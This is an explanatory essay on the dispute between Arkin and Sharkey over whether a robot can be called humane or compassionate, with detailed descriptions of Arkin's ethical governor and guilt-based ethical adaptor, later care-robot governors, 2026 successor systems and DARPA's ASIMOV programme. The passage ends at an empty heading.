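# Can a machine be humane? The dispute over compassion, judgment and ethical governors

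## The words and the machines in dispute

An ethical governor is software that checks each action an autonomous machine proposes against coded rules and blocks any they forbid. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea for armed robots with funding from the US Army Research Office. He used words usually reserved for people, above all "humane", to describe the robots that might result, and engineers and philosophers have argued since about whether such words can be true of a machine.

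In *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009), Arkin argued that robots can be better than soldiers at some kinds of fighting and "more humane in the battlefield than humans". His main reason was that soldiers break the laws of war out of anger, fear, frustration and vengeance, while engineers can build robots without these emotions or any need to protect themselves. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, answered in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that people can put a machine to humane use, but that "it makes no sense to talk of an inanimate object being humane". In his view, the word implies kindness, mercy and compassion, which the program does not contain, and so misleads the people who decide whether to field the weapon.

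The two men are not quite contradicting each other. Arkin was making a forecast, and he stressed that its key word was "ultimately". Sharkey's objection concerns what one can sensibly say. Suppose that trials one day showed robots killing fewer civilians than soldiers do: Arkin would have his evidence, and Sharkey could accept every number and still refuse the adjective. (Sharkey also doubts the forecast, but that is a separate objection.)

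### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The armed Predator and Reaper drones of 2009 did not qualify, because people supervised them directly. Arkin expected this to change because the time for deciding whether to shoot was becoming too short for a remote operator to make an informed choice. The Israeli Harpy munition already fitted the definition in a narrow way. As Sharkey describes it, the Harpy loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a database and dives onto the radar unless it is friendly.

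The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, bind whoever uses such a weapon. Distinction is the duty to tell fighters from civilians and attack only the fighters. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked either. The Harpy can tell hostile radars from friendly ones, but not whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Sharkey adds that there is no definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 convention relies on common sense.

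Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divides it into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a munition to minimize collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In his example, 200 children are in a school near the target, and the software finds a bomb that would kill fifty of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike there at all. Arkin had argued that robots could calculate proportionality better than people can. Sharkey replies that this is true, at most, of the easy problem, and that the hard one requires a commander who can weigh the situation and answer for the decision.

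Armies add rules of engagement to the laws of war, to tell their troops when they may use force. Arkin wanted robots either to follow both sets of rules or to stay off the battlefield. But the law could not settle his dispute with Sharkey over the word "humane". On Sharkey's reading, the law requires people to use machines with restraint and respect for humanity, but does not require the machines themselves to be humane. Whether a robot could be called humane would therefore remain an open question even if it followed every rule.

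### What "humane" describes

"Humane" began as a variant of "human" and, according to Dictionary.com's entry for *humane*, narrowed to its present senses in the eighteenth century. Noah Webster's 1828 definition still connects it to human beings: "Having the feelings and dispositions proper to man". By this definition, a humane person has certain feelings that lead to kindness towards those in distress. The phrase "humane prison guards" in Merriam-Webster's entry for *humane* uses the word in the same sense.

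Acts are less straightforward. Wiktionary's entry for *humane* gives the example that beheading is more humane than drawing and quartering. This is true whatever the headsman feels, because the comparison is between amounts of suffering. But people also call an act humane because of its motive. If one guard brings a prisoner water out of pity and another does so because the rota requires it, most speakers would probably call the first guard's act humane readily and hesitate over the second, even though the prisoner gets to drink in both cases.

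Whether treatment is humane often depends more on how it is organized than on anyone's motives. According to WordUp, a learner's dictionary, "humane" tends to describe systems, policies and environments, such as a humane prison. A prison can become more humane because the government has paid for more cells, even if the guards and their attitudes don't change.

The word "humane" can also describe devices. *On "Humane," OED-Style*, a post on the blog Animal Person, reproduces the full *Oxford English Dictionary* entry, which includes a sense for weapons and implements that "inflict less pain than others of their kind". The examples include a 1904 newspaper report that doctors were calling certain bullets humane, and a British Act of 1920 that mentions the butcher's "humane killer", an implement for slaughtering cattle painlessly. The animal-welfare charity RSPCA makes the same distinction in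 *What does the term humane killing or humane slaughter mean?*, where the word means compassion or benevolence when applied to a person and causing less pain than the alternatives when applied to an instrument.

The *Agreement On International Humane Trapping Standards* (1998), between the European Community, Canada and Russia, sets measurable thresholds for the device sense of "humane". A killing trap passes if, in tests on at least twelve animals of a species, at least 80 per cent become unconscious within a time limit and stay so until they die. The limit is 45 seconds for stoats, 120 for martens and sables and 300 for other species. A trap that only holds the animal passes if, in tests on at least twenty animals, at least 80 per cent show none of the listed signs of poor welfare, which include fractures, amputation and severe self-biting. These tests measure a trap's effects on animals,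 so failing them is not taken to mean that the trap is callous. The thresholds have legal force. According to the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust, the Fenn trap became illegal for catching stoats in Britain on 1 April 2020 because in tests it did not reliably kill them within 45 seconds, though trappers may still use it for other species.

So Sharkey's sentence is too strong as a remark about English, because English speakers have called inanimate objects humane for more than a century. But this usage does little to help Arkin. When people call a trap humane, they are comparing it with other traps, and Arkin was comparing robots with soldiers. He needs a sense of the word that covers both. The obvious candidate is the sense that describes conduct, and elsewhere in the same article Arkin writes that robots may "behave in a more humane manner" than people under the strain of battle. Much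 of his disagreement with Sharkey is about whether conduct can be humane without a humane agent behind it.

### Compassion and its neighbours

Kindness, mercy and compassion, which Sharkey mentions together, come apart in ordinary life, and so do empathy and sympathy.

Compassion is concern at another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it. For example, a woman hears that her widowed neighbour has stopped cooking for himself, is troubled by it, and takes him some soup. Theories differ on whether the concern has to be a feeling, or whether it is enough that his suffering matters to her and leads her to help.

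Empathy is grasping or sharing what another feels, and it need not lead to helping. A card player who senses an opponent's fear and raises the stake has empathised without helping. In *Understanding A.I.* (2020), the philosopher Susanne Schmetkamp reports that philosophers usually distinguish empathy, which leads first of all to comprehension, from compassion, which aims at the other's good. She also warns that empathy has no agreed definition, and that one research project on social robots includes helpful behaviour in its definition. Two people who disagree about whether a robot has empathy may therefore only be using different definitions.

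Schmetkamp groups sympathy with compassion, as an attitude that favours the other person's well-being. In everyday English, sympathy is the milder of the two. Someone who signs the office card for a colleague whose father has died is sorry and wishes her well, but may do nothing more.

Mercy is sparing someone whom one is permitted to harm. A landlord is merciful if he could lawfully evict a tenant for unpaid rent but lets her stay through the winter. According to WordUp, "compassionate" stresses pity and the wish to help, while "merciful" stresses restraint when harsher treatment was possible. This distinction matters for the ethical governor because a program that only blocks forbidden attacks does nothing about permitted ones, and mercy applies only to permitted attacks.

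### Having, displaying and simulating

Having a state means being in it, displaying it means showing its outward signs, and simulating it means modeling or imitating it. A nurse on a bad ward may have pity and hide it. An actor can display grief without feeling it. A psychologist's program that computes how grief fades over the months simulates grief without displaying it, since its only output is a column of figures.

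Schmetkamp uses Sophia, a humanoid robot with 60 facial expressions, as an example of a robot that displays emotion. Schmetkamp holds that such robots express emotions without having them in any full sense, though they might have something analogous. In a passage from his book that Sharkey quotes, Arkin contends that a system which abides strictly by the laws of war "does exhibit compassion". "Exhibit" could mean either that the robot shows signs of compassion or that it has compassion.

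In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave sceptics their standard comparison for doubting that a good enough simulation of a mental state amounts to having it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to think a simulation of understanding would understand anything. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, Reichert notes that the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the comparison in a recent paper. Reichert accepts it as a warning against equating a simulation with the thing it simulates, but does not think it settles the matter by itself.

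Arithmetic suggests the opposite, since a program that simulates someone adding 5 and 7 arrives at 12 and so has added them. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, the philosopher Larry Hauser reasons that his calculator calculates, that calculating is a kind of thinking, and that the calculator therefore thinks, a conclusion most people would reject. He finds most attempts to avoid this conclusion inadequate, because a standard strict enough to exclude the calculator may also exclude people or leave no way to verify who meets it. Searle was willing to grant that an adding machine can calculate, but he denied that the numbers mean anything to it.

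*Another Objection to the Turing Test*, a page from Grinnell College, summarises the philosopher Jack Copeland's distinction between two kinds of simulation. One kind, such as a glass diamond, lacks essential features of the original. The other, such as a laboratory-grown diamond, is exactly like the original except that it came about in an unusual way.

David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes a test for which properties a computer can replicate and which it can only simulate. The test considers the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. Chalmers calls this pattern the system's causal topology, and he calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that leaves the pattern intact. Flying is not an invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology without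 flying. Digestion is not one either, because if the organs were gradually replaced with metal parts that interact in the same pattern, food would eventually stop breaking down. A suitably designed computer model shares the pattern, so it replicates the properties that depend on the pattern alone and only simulates the others. A computer can only simulate a hurricane, for example, because a real one needs wind and air. Chalmers argues that a computer can replicate most mental properties, including conscious experience. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, rejects this, holding that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition, in which he includes feeling, but cannot implement it.

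Whether compassion is more like a storm, which a computer can only simulate, or a sum, which it can actually do, depends on what we take to be essential to compassion. If it is the effect on the sufferer, Searle's comparison fails, because an armed robot acts outside the computer, and a person it refrains from shooting really does live. If it is an organisation of the mind, in which someone's suffering registers, carries weight against other aims and prompts help, then compassion looks more like arithmetic. But a program would need to have that organisation, and one that produced the same restraint by a simpler route would not pass Chalmers's test. If it is a feeling, the answer depends on the dispute between Chalmers and Harnad, which nobody knows how to settle by experiment.

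The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people withhold unless certain stereotypical conditions hold, and that nothing scientific is at stake. One could take the same deflationary view of "humane". Once everyone agrees on what the robot does and how it works, there may be no further fact for Arkin and Sharkey to dispute. Sharkey could reply that a choice of word can still do harm if generals and legislators act on it.

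Arkin holds that humane conduct is enough, so a machine that spares people more reliably than soldiers do should be called humane. Sharkey holds that the word misdescribes a program, and that using it obscures both what the machine cannot do and which people are responsible for it. A third position is that compassion requires someone who can care, so even a perfect record of restraint is not compassion if the machine cannot care. The fourth is that a machine with the right inner organisation could have compassion of its own.

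## How the ethical governor and its guilt variable work

Arkin's group built a prototype of the ethical governor in 2009 and tested it on simulated drones. It is named after James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the engine running within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When it blocks a lethal action, the robot does nothing, and the governor tells the robot's planning software and the human operator which rule led it to do so. Dennis and Fisher write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that researchers generally credit the governor as the first working implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

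In the tests, the robot's controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. (Arkin's group expected that a robot in actual service would have limits in the controller too.)

### From evidence to permission

The governor first turns sensor data and mission files into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". A kill zone is an area where commanders have authorised attacks. The governor repeats this step each time the controller proposes an action.

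It then compares them with its rules. Each rule is a record containing a type (prohibition or obligation), a legal origin, a description for human readers, an on-off switch and a logical formula. The formula for protecting cultural property, for example, is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions taken from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

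The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. Four conditions must then hold before it fires:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty, by a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. Every active prohibition is false.
3. At least one active obligation to fire is true.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected collateral damage within the permitted limit.

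If a prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

The third condition makes the governor stricter than the laws of war, which allow attacks on enemy soldiers but don't require them. A robot with this governor fires only if a rule of engagement requires the attack, so it will spare some people it could lawfully kill. It spares them because no rule requires it to attack them, although the result looks a little like mercy. Whoever writes the rules of engagement can remove this protection by adding an obligation to attack.

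### Carnage and military necessity

To meet the fourth condition, the governor searches for a way to carry out the attack. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the release points from which that weapon would succeed, discarding any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining point it computes a variable called carnage, from the estimated damage to buildings and the estimated casualties among noncombatants, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the point with the lowest carnage and checks the result against this table:

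| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the collateral damage would be too high for the target's importance, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, it suppresses the attack. Arkin's group made up the values in the table for the demonstration. At level 5 the table sets no limit on collateral damage, but the prohibitions, such as the one protecting hospitals, still apply.

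The search deals with Sharkey's easy problem of proportionality. The governor also uses the table to answer his hard problem, whether to strike at all, but it does so by applying decisions people have already made about how important the target is and how much civilian harm each level of importance can justify.

The search also stops as soon as it finds an acceptable result. It minimises carnage among the release points for one weapon, but does not then check whether a smaller weapon would do less harm. This fits poorly with the Principle of Double Intention, which Arkin's group took from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Under that principle, attackers must not intend civilian deaths and must also deliberately reduce them as far as possible.

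### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group ran the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe one scenario in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as loosely modeled on a real event. In it, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes to attack them. The governor determines that it has identified the target, that the target is a group of soldiers in the kill zone, and that a cultural landmark is nearby, because the prototype counts a cemetery as one. The prohibition on attacking cultural property therefore applies, and the governor suppresses the attack.

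Most people would probably approve of the outcome, but the rule that stopped the attack concerns the place, not the funeral. It would not have protected the same soldiers if they had been burying a comrade in an open field. A soldier who held fire out of respect for the mourners would have done so there too.

In the second, harder scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition in itself, and a rule of engagement requires it. The governor searches for a release point for the GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb. It rejects points from which the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals, or the apartment building, because the harm would be excessive for a target of this importance. Eventually it finds a point that spares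 both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor allows the strike because the mission has a necessity of 2, at which the table permits low collateral damage.

Arkin's group wrote that in this search the program selects the "most effective yet humane" weapon. The drone was also carrying Hellfire missiles. In the hypothetical figures the group published, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy and endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet. The Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance and endangers them within 20 feet. A Hellfire might well have spared the taxi, but it would probably have failed to stop the convoy. The program never made this comparison, because the bomb had already passed. If a humane weapon is one that causes less suffering than others of its kind, the word fits the missile better. Here "humane" seems to mean only that the expected harm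 was within the limit.

### The ethical adaptor

The governor acts before an attack, and its companion program, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards by raising a number called guilt when things have gone worse than expected. Arkin and colleagues chose guilt from a psychologist's list of moral emotions because guilt concerns a particular act and can lead a person to behave differently next time.

After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The adaptor compares this figure with the governor's forecast, and guilt rises if the actual damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can raise it too. The amount comes from a formula that Arkin's group adapted from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation:

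guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the guilt-inducing power of the situation, *θ* is a threshold people set for the robot at the start of the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the mission's importance. *β* is a weighted sum of four quantities, plus an adjustment the operator can enter.

In the published example, an unmanned helicopter carrying guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun bombs an enemy unit. The governor has forecast no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. In fact the bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. The adaptor computes:

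| Component | Quantity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond those allowed | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond that allowed | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The example counts zero times infinity as zero, although it is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. The products therefore add up to 0 + 2 + 50 + 25 = 77. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75. With no threshold or operator adjustment, the robot's guilt is 0.75 × 77 = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100.

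The two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 points to this total. The rest comes from the two quantities of 1 in the lower rows, each of which records that the damage was one level worse than forecast ("low" instead of "none"), not a number of people or buildings. The adaptor responds mainly to damage that is worse than predicted. If the people in the taxi had died exactly as the governor predicted, the robot's own assessment would have added no guilt, though an operator's criticism still could.

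This is sensible engineering, because a robot that has just misjudged the effects of a bomb is likely to misjudge the next one and should not have the chance. But it leaves out much of what guilt involves, since people also feel guilty about harm they foresaw and went ahead with. Arkin's group deliberately excluded such cases by stipulating that guilt should result only from unintended effects.

Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes, because the group wanted a system that could only become less destructive as its errors accumulated. The adaptor groups weapons into classes by destructive power and disables each class when guilt reaches its threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive class. In the example, a guilt value of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with Hellfires, again killing more noncombatants than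 forecast, and guilt reaches the maximum. The adaptor disables every weapon, but the helicopter can still do reconnaissance. An operator may override the adaptor by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an outside review.

The same harm adds less guilt on a more important mission. The scaling factor is 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same bombing would add 77, 57.75 or 38.5 points. If every attack went equally wrong, a robot would lose all its weapons after the second attack on a low-importance or medium-importance mission, and after the third on a high-importance one. The governor's table has already allowed more collateral damage for more important targets, and the adaptor then discounts the damage beyond that allowance as well. This weakens the defense that the laws of war also weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

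Arkin and colleagues state that they assigned the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders. They explain in a footnote that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable, not to an inner sense of guilt like a person's. They had no comparable variable for compassion, although they contended that a robot that strictly follows the rules exhibits it. Georgia Tech was less restrained in its publicity. It published a July 2009 interview with Arkin about the adaptor as *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009), and the project page, Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, describes the research as generating "an artificial conscience".

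### What the prototypes did not include

Both programs depend on correctly identifying the people and objects in front of the robot. The perception software is supposed to give the governor a label, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a measure of certainty. Arkin's group did not build software that could do this reliably in battle. They treated this ability as a major assumption of the research and acknowledged that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines eventually to do it better than people, because robots can carry more kinds of sensor, process data faster and draw on many viewpoints at once. Dennis and Fisher point out that the test scenarios gave the governor the information it needed at the outset.

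Sharkey's objection that nobody can define "civilian" in code applies to this missing part. A governor can apply its rules correctly and still permit an attack on a wedding party if the perception software has labeled the guests as fighters. The certainty threshold helps only if the software assigns low certainty to labels that are likely to be wrong.

The group had also not implemented the adaptor's planned review after each mission, which would have been able to add new prohibitions to the governor's rules so that the robot would avoid repeating a mistake. Without it, the prototype could disarm a robot that had made mistakes but could not learn from them. It had no way to make amends either, though the group knew of a psychological model in which guilt eases once a person has the chance to repair the harm.

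All the published tests of the two programs were simulations that used invented figures for weapons, necessity and guilt. They show that the software applies its rules correctly when its information is correct. They don't test Arkin's forecast that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers. Testing that would require at least a robot that could identify its targets and a comparison with soldiers in similar situations.

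### Governors outside the battlefield

This kind of governor can stop a robot from doing harm, but it cannot make the robot set out to help anyone. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a different checker, which Dennis and Fisher describe as an ethical consequence engine. It simulates the likely results of the robot's possible actions, including the movements of people nearby, and scores each result partly by how close it would bring a person to danger. The robot can then leave its own task to intercept someone heading for a hazard. Winfield's group ran versions of the engine on two kinds of small physical robot. The robot's "motive" is a term in a weighted sum. But if compassion includes a motive to relieve suffering, this design comes closer to it in behaviour than the governor does, because the robot sometimes acts for another's sake when no one has proposed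 a harmful action.

Arkin also adapted the governor for patient care. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, and caregivers may misread a blank face as indifference. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin describe a governor for a robot that would sit with a patient and caregiver and intervene when either person's dignity was threatened. Because the robot has to choose among several responses, not just permit or forbid an action, they replaced the original constraints with if-then rules. The six rules cover yelling, foul language, interrupting, prolonged silence, leaving the session early and risks to safety. To detect yelling, for example, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes and reacts if the voice stays above that level by a set margin for long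 enough.

The robot's replies are scripted. One of the clinical manuals behind the rules advises showing empathy towards an angry patient, and the robot does this by turning its head and choosing at random between two lines, one of which is "Let's calm down now." It displays empathy without any component that represents what the patient feels. Although the system is meant to protect patients' dignity, all the rules except the safety rule concern the patient's behaviour, so a caregiver who shouted at the patient would not trigger the rule against yelling. An expert in Parkinson's disease who reviewed the system advised that the robot's interventions should not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised the rules and responses. They still planned to test the system with focus groups and then in a clinic.

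This governor was one half of a five-year project with Tufts University. According to the project's page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the other half was an ethical adaptor that modeled the relationship between patient and caregiver. It estimated the patient's shame and the empathy the caregiver showed, and treated too large a gap between them as a threat to the patient's dignity. The term "shame" is less contentious here than "guilt" was for the earlier variable, because patients do feel shame and the only doubt is whether the estimate is accurate.

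In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to go further and add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to robots that look after children or old people. He also warned that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines, which could do harm if left unchecked. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) took a step toward adding these emotions by reusing the guilt formula and labeling the result "Empathy". The scaling factor, which had reflected the mission's importance, now reflected how necessary an empathic response was. The Empathy value would help a robot choose between the recommendations of different ethical theories, for example when deciding whether to lose a game on purpose to a frustrated child.

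Any difference between guilt in one program and empathy in the other has to come from what goes into the formula and what the robot does with the result, because the arithmetic doesn't distinguish them. In the 2009 adaptor, the input was civilian casualties and the effect was to disable weapons. Both have at least some connection with guilt. The 2019 paper describes research that was just beginning, and its inputs and effects are much less definite.

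### Recent versions

Researchers were still building governors in 2026. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe one for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. The governor has nine rules, which allow for exceptions. Under one rule, the robot should show the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it should encourage the patient. If it has already encouraged them, it should ask how they are and what they would like. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it should suspend the session and alert a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one listed.

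De Sanctis and colleagues classify this rule as "ethical" and "empathetic". Calling the rule empathetic is easier to defend than calling the robot empathetic, because people wrote the rule with the patient's feelings in mind. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, and found that the checking added negligible delay.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) keeps Arkin's separation between choosing actions and checking them. A "moral module" determines what kinds of action are permissible, and a separate module chooses among the permissible actions to achieve the system's goals. The architecture also provides for something like the review that Arkin's group never implemented. When a human overseer or an expert committee finds that the system has misbehaved, they specify what it should have done and why, and the moral module uses this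 to revise its reasoning.

Guilt has returned too. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name Arkin's governor among the closest antecedents of their own supervisory filter. The filter takes the action *u*₀ that a machine proposes and looks for the action *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *η*Ψ(*u*)

The first term measures how far the filter departs from the original proposal. Ψ is a weighted total of how badly the action violates each norm, and is zero if it violates none. *η* sets how much violations matter compared with keeping the original proposal. Arkin's governor vetoes any attack that breaks a prohibition, whereas this filter may allow a small violation if avoiding it would require a large change.

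Batzorig and colleagues define "mechanical guilt" as the sum of the violations over time, *D*₀ + *γD*₁ + *γ*²*D*₂ and so on, where *D* is the violation at each step and *γ* is a discount factor no greater than 1. Like Arkin's variable, it cannot fall, because no term is negative. But it grows with every violation, predicted or not, and later violations count for less if *γ* is below 1. It also doesn't switch anything off. The researchers offer it as a figure that human overseers can monitor.

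They tested the filter on four simulated agents crossing a shared space towards random destinations. Without it, the agents came too close to one another in 18.7 per cent of time steps. A version that considered only each agent's own conduct reduced this only to 17.9 per cent. The full version, which also considered pairs of agents and the whole group, reduced it to 2.4 per cent and cut mechanical guilt to 13 per cent of its original level. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent. These results are useful for avoiding collisions, but the researchers had not yet tried the filter on physical robots. The "guilt" in this experiment comes from moving points getting too close together. Researchers were still using the word in 2026, although the formula, trigger and effect had all changed since 2009.

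### Weapons in service and the ASIMOV programme

Arkin's papers on the governor do not report that it has been installed in any weapon in service. An army or manufacturer could have built something similar without disclosing it, since they have little reason to publish their targeting software.

The US military has taken up the related problem of testing whether an autonomous weapon behaves acceptably. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes as lasting 24 months in two phases. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme's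 manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA specified that ASIMOV was not building weapons or autonomous systems, or designing algorithms for them, so the programme does not put a governor into any system.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, including two from Lockheed Martin, reuses the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi as a test case. Evaluators would run a weapon's software through many simulated variations of the scene. Its score would depend on how it behaved, how ethically difficult the scene was, and what its design and testing records showed about its capabilities. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it improves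 on that minimum. Letters mark ethical capabilities beyond what the law requires, with an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm as far as possible.

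## The view that humane conduct is enough

The claim that a rule-following robot exhibits compassion takes up only a few sentences in the paper by Arkin and colleagues on moral decision-making. They amount to a short argument:

1. The laws of war already contain compassion "to a significant degree".
2. The software requires the robot to obey those laws, and its rules of engagement, strictly.
3. The robot therefore exhibits compassion for civilians, the wounded, civilian property, other noncombatants and the environment.

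The first premise is plausible, since the rule against shooting a wounded enemy requires every soldier to do what pity would lead some of them to do anyway. The second describes what the software is designed to do, and it is true only to the extent that the robot identifies people correctly. But the conclusion also needs a premise that Arkin's group leaves unstated, which is that anyone or anything that does what a compassionate law requires exhibits compassion. Suppose a parliament, moved by the hardship of disabled people, grants them a pension, and payroll software deducts the tax that pays for it. Nobody would call the software compassionate, even though it carries out a compassionate law without error. Nobody would call an employer compassionate for paying the tax only to avoid a fine, either.

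The list of beneficiaries also includes things that cannot suffer, such as bridges and parked cars, so nobody can have compassion for them. The list seems to match what the law protects, which suggests that "compassion" here means little more than lawful restraint.

Arkin's group was open about some of this. They wrote that their design had no way to introduce compassion directly as an emotion, which some might consider "a serious deficit in a battlefield robot", and they put this down to a shortage of psychological models to build on. Their footnote denying that the robot feels guilt presumably applies to compassion as well, since compassion did not even have a variable. (The main text is less careful. It describes the guilt formula as computing how much guilt the robot "should experience".)

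If the robot feels nothing, "exhibit" could mean that its conduct reflects the compassion of the people who wrote the law, as a wheelchair ramp reflects the consideration of whoever had it built. Sharkey could accept this, because the compassion would still be human. "Exhibit" could also mean that the robot treats people as a compassionate soldier would, and that exhibiting compassion requires nothing more. Arkin and Sharkey really disagree only if Arkin means the second.

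Arkin's later remarks fit the second reading. In a 2017 Robohub interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he defined an ethical robot as one that can comply with human ethical and social norms, and he called the adaptor's mechanism an "analogue of guilt". He also said that nobody could yet program all of human morality, or even all the laws of war, and that such robots should work only in narrow situations such as clearing a building. A robot that exhibited compassion in this sense would do so only in those situations.

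### Judging people by appearances

Arkin's group did not defend the missing premise, but several philosophers have argued for something like it. They begin from the fact that nobody can inspect another person's feelings. A patient who thinks her nurse is compassionate is judging by how he speaks to her, how long he stays and whether he remembers the extra blanket. If conduct is good enough evidence about the nurse, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

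Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, points out that people trust, blame and love one another without first proving that others have minds. Even a court deciding whether a killer was responsible cannot look into his mind, so it reconstructs the crime from outward evidence and tries to imagine the positions of killer and victim. Coeckelbergh proposes treating robots the same way. If a robot appears to be a moral agent, people may ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to it and leave open what is going on inside.

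The comparison is flawed because a court uses appearances as evidence of the defendant's actual state of mind. If a diary turned up after the trial and proved that the killer had planned the murder for months, the judges would conclude that they had been wrong about him, not that he had merely begun to appear different. Coeckelbergh grants that some reconstructions are more adequate than others, but it is hard to see what makes them so unless there is a fact about the killer's state of mind. He also thinks virtual responsibility deserves virtual blame at most, so by the same reasoning a robot that appeared compassionate would have only virtual compassion.

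Appearances can also mislead systematically. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, report that people with Parkinson's disease can describe their feelings accurately, but that others often ignore what they say because their faces don't move. Both health professionals and lay people make this mistake. Coeckelbergh could reply that the patient's words are also part of how she appears, and that a careful observer would give them more weight than her face. This reply is reasonable, but it makes a person's conduct as a whole the standard, and a robot would have to meet that standard across a similar range of conduct.

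In *Moral appearances*, Coeckelbergh (2010) warns that robots programmed only to follow rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous, and argues that engineers might instead build robots that learn to create the appearance of emotions. Arkin expected his robots to be safer than soldiers partly because they would follow rules without fear or anger. The word "psychopathic" seems unfair to them, since a human psychopath is dangerous largely because rules fail to restrain him, and the governor's purpose is to restrain the robot. Nor would the appearance of emotion help the people the robot is aiming at, who are better off with an expressionless robot that holds its fire than with one that looks distressed and shoots. For Arkin's purposes, what matters is how the robot treats people, whatever emotions it displays.

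### Morality without a mind

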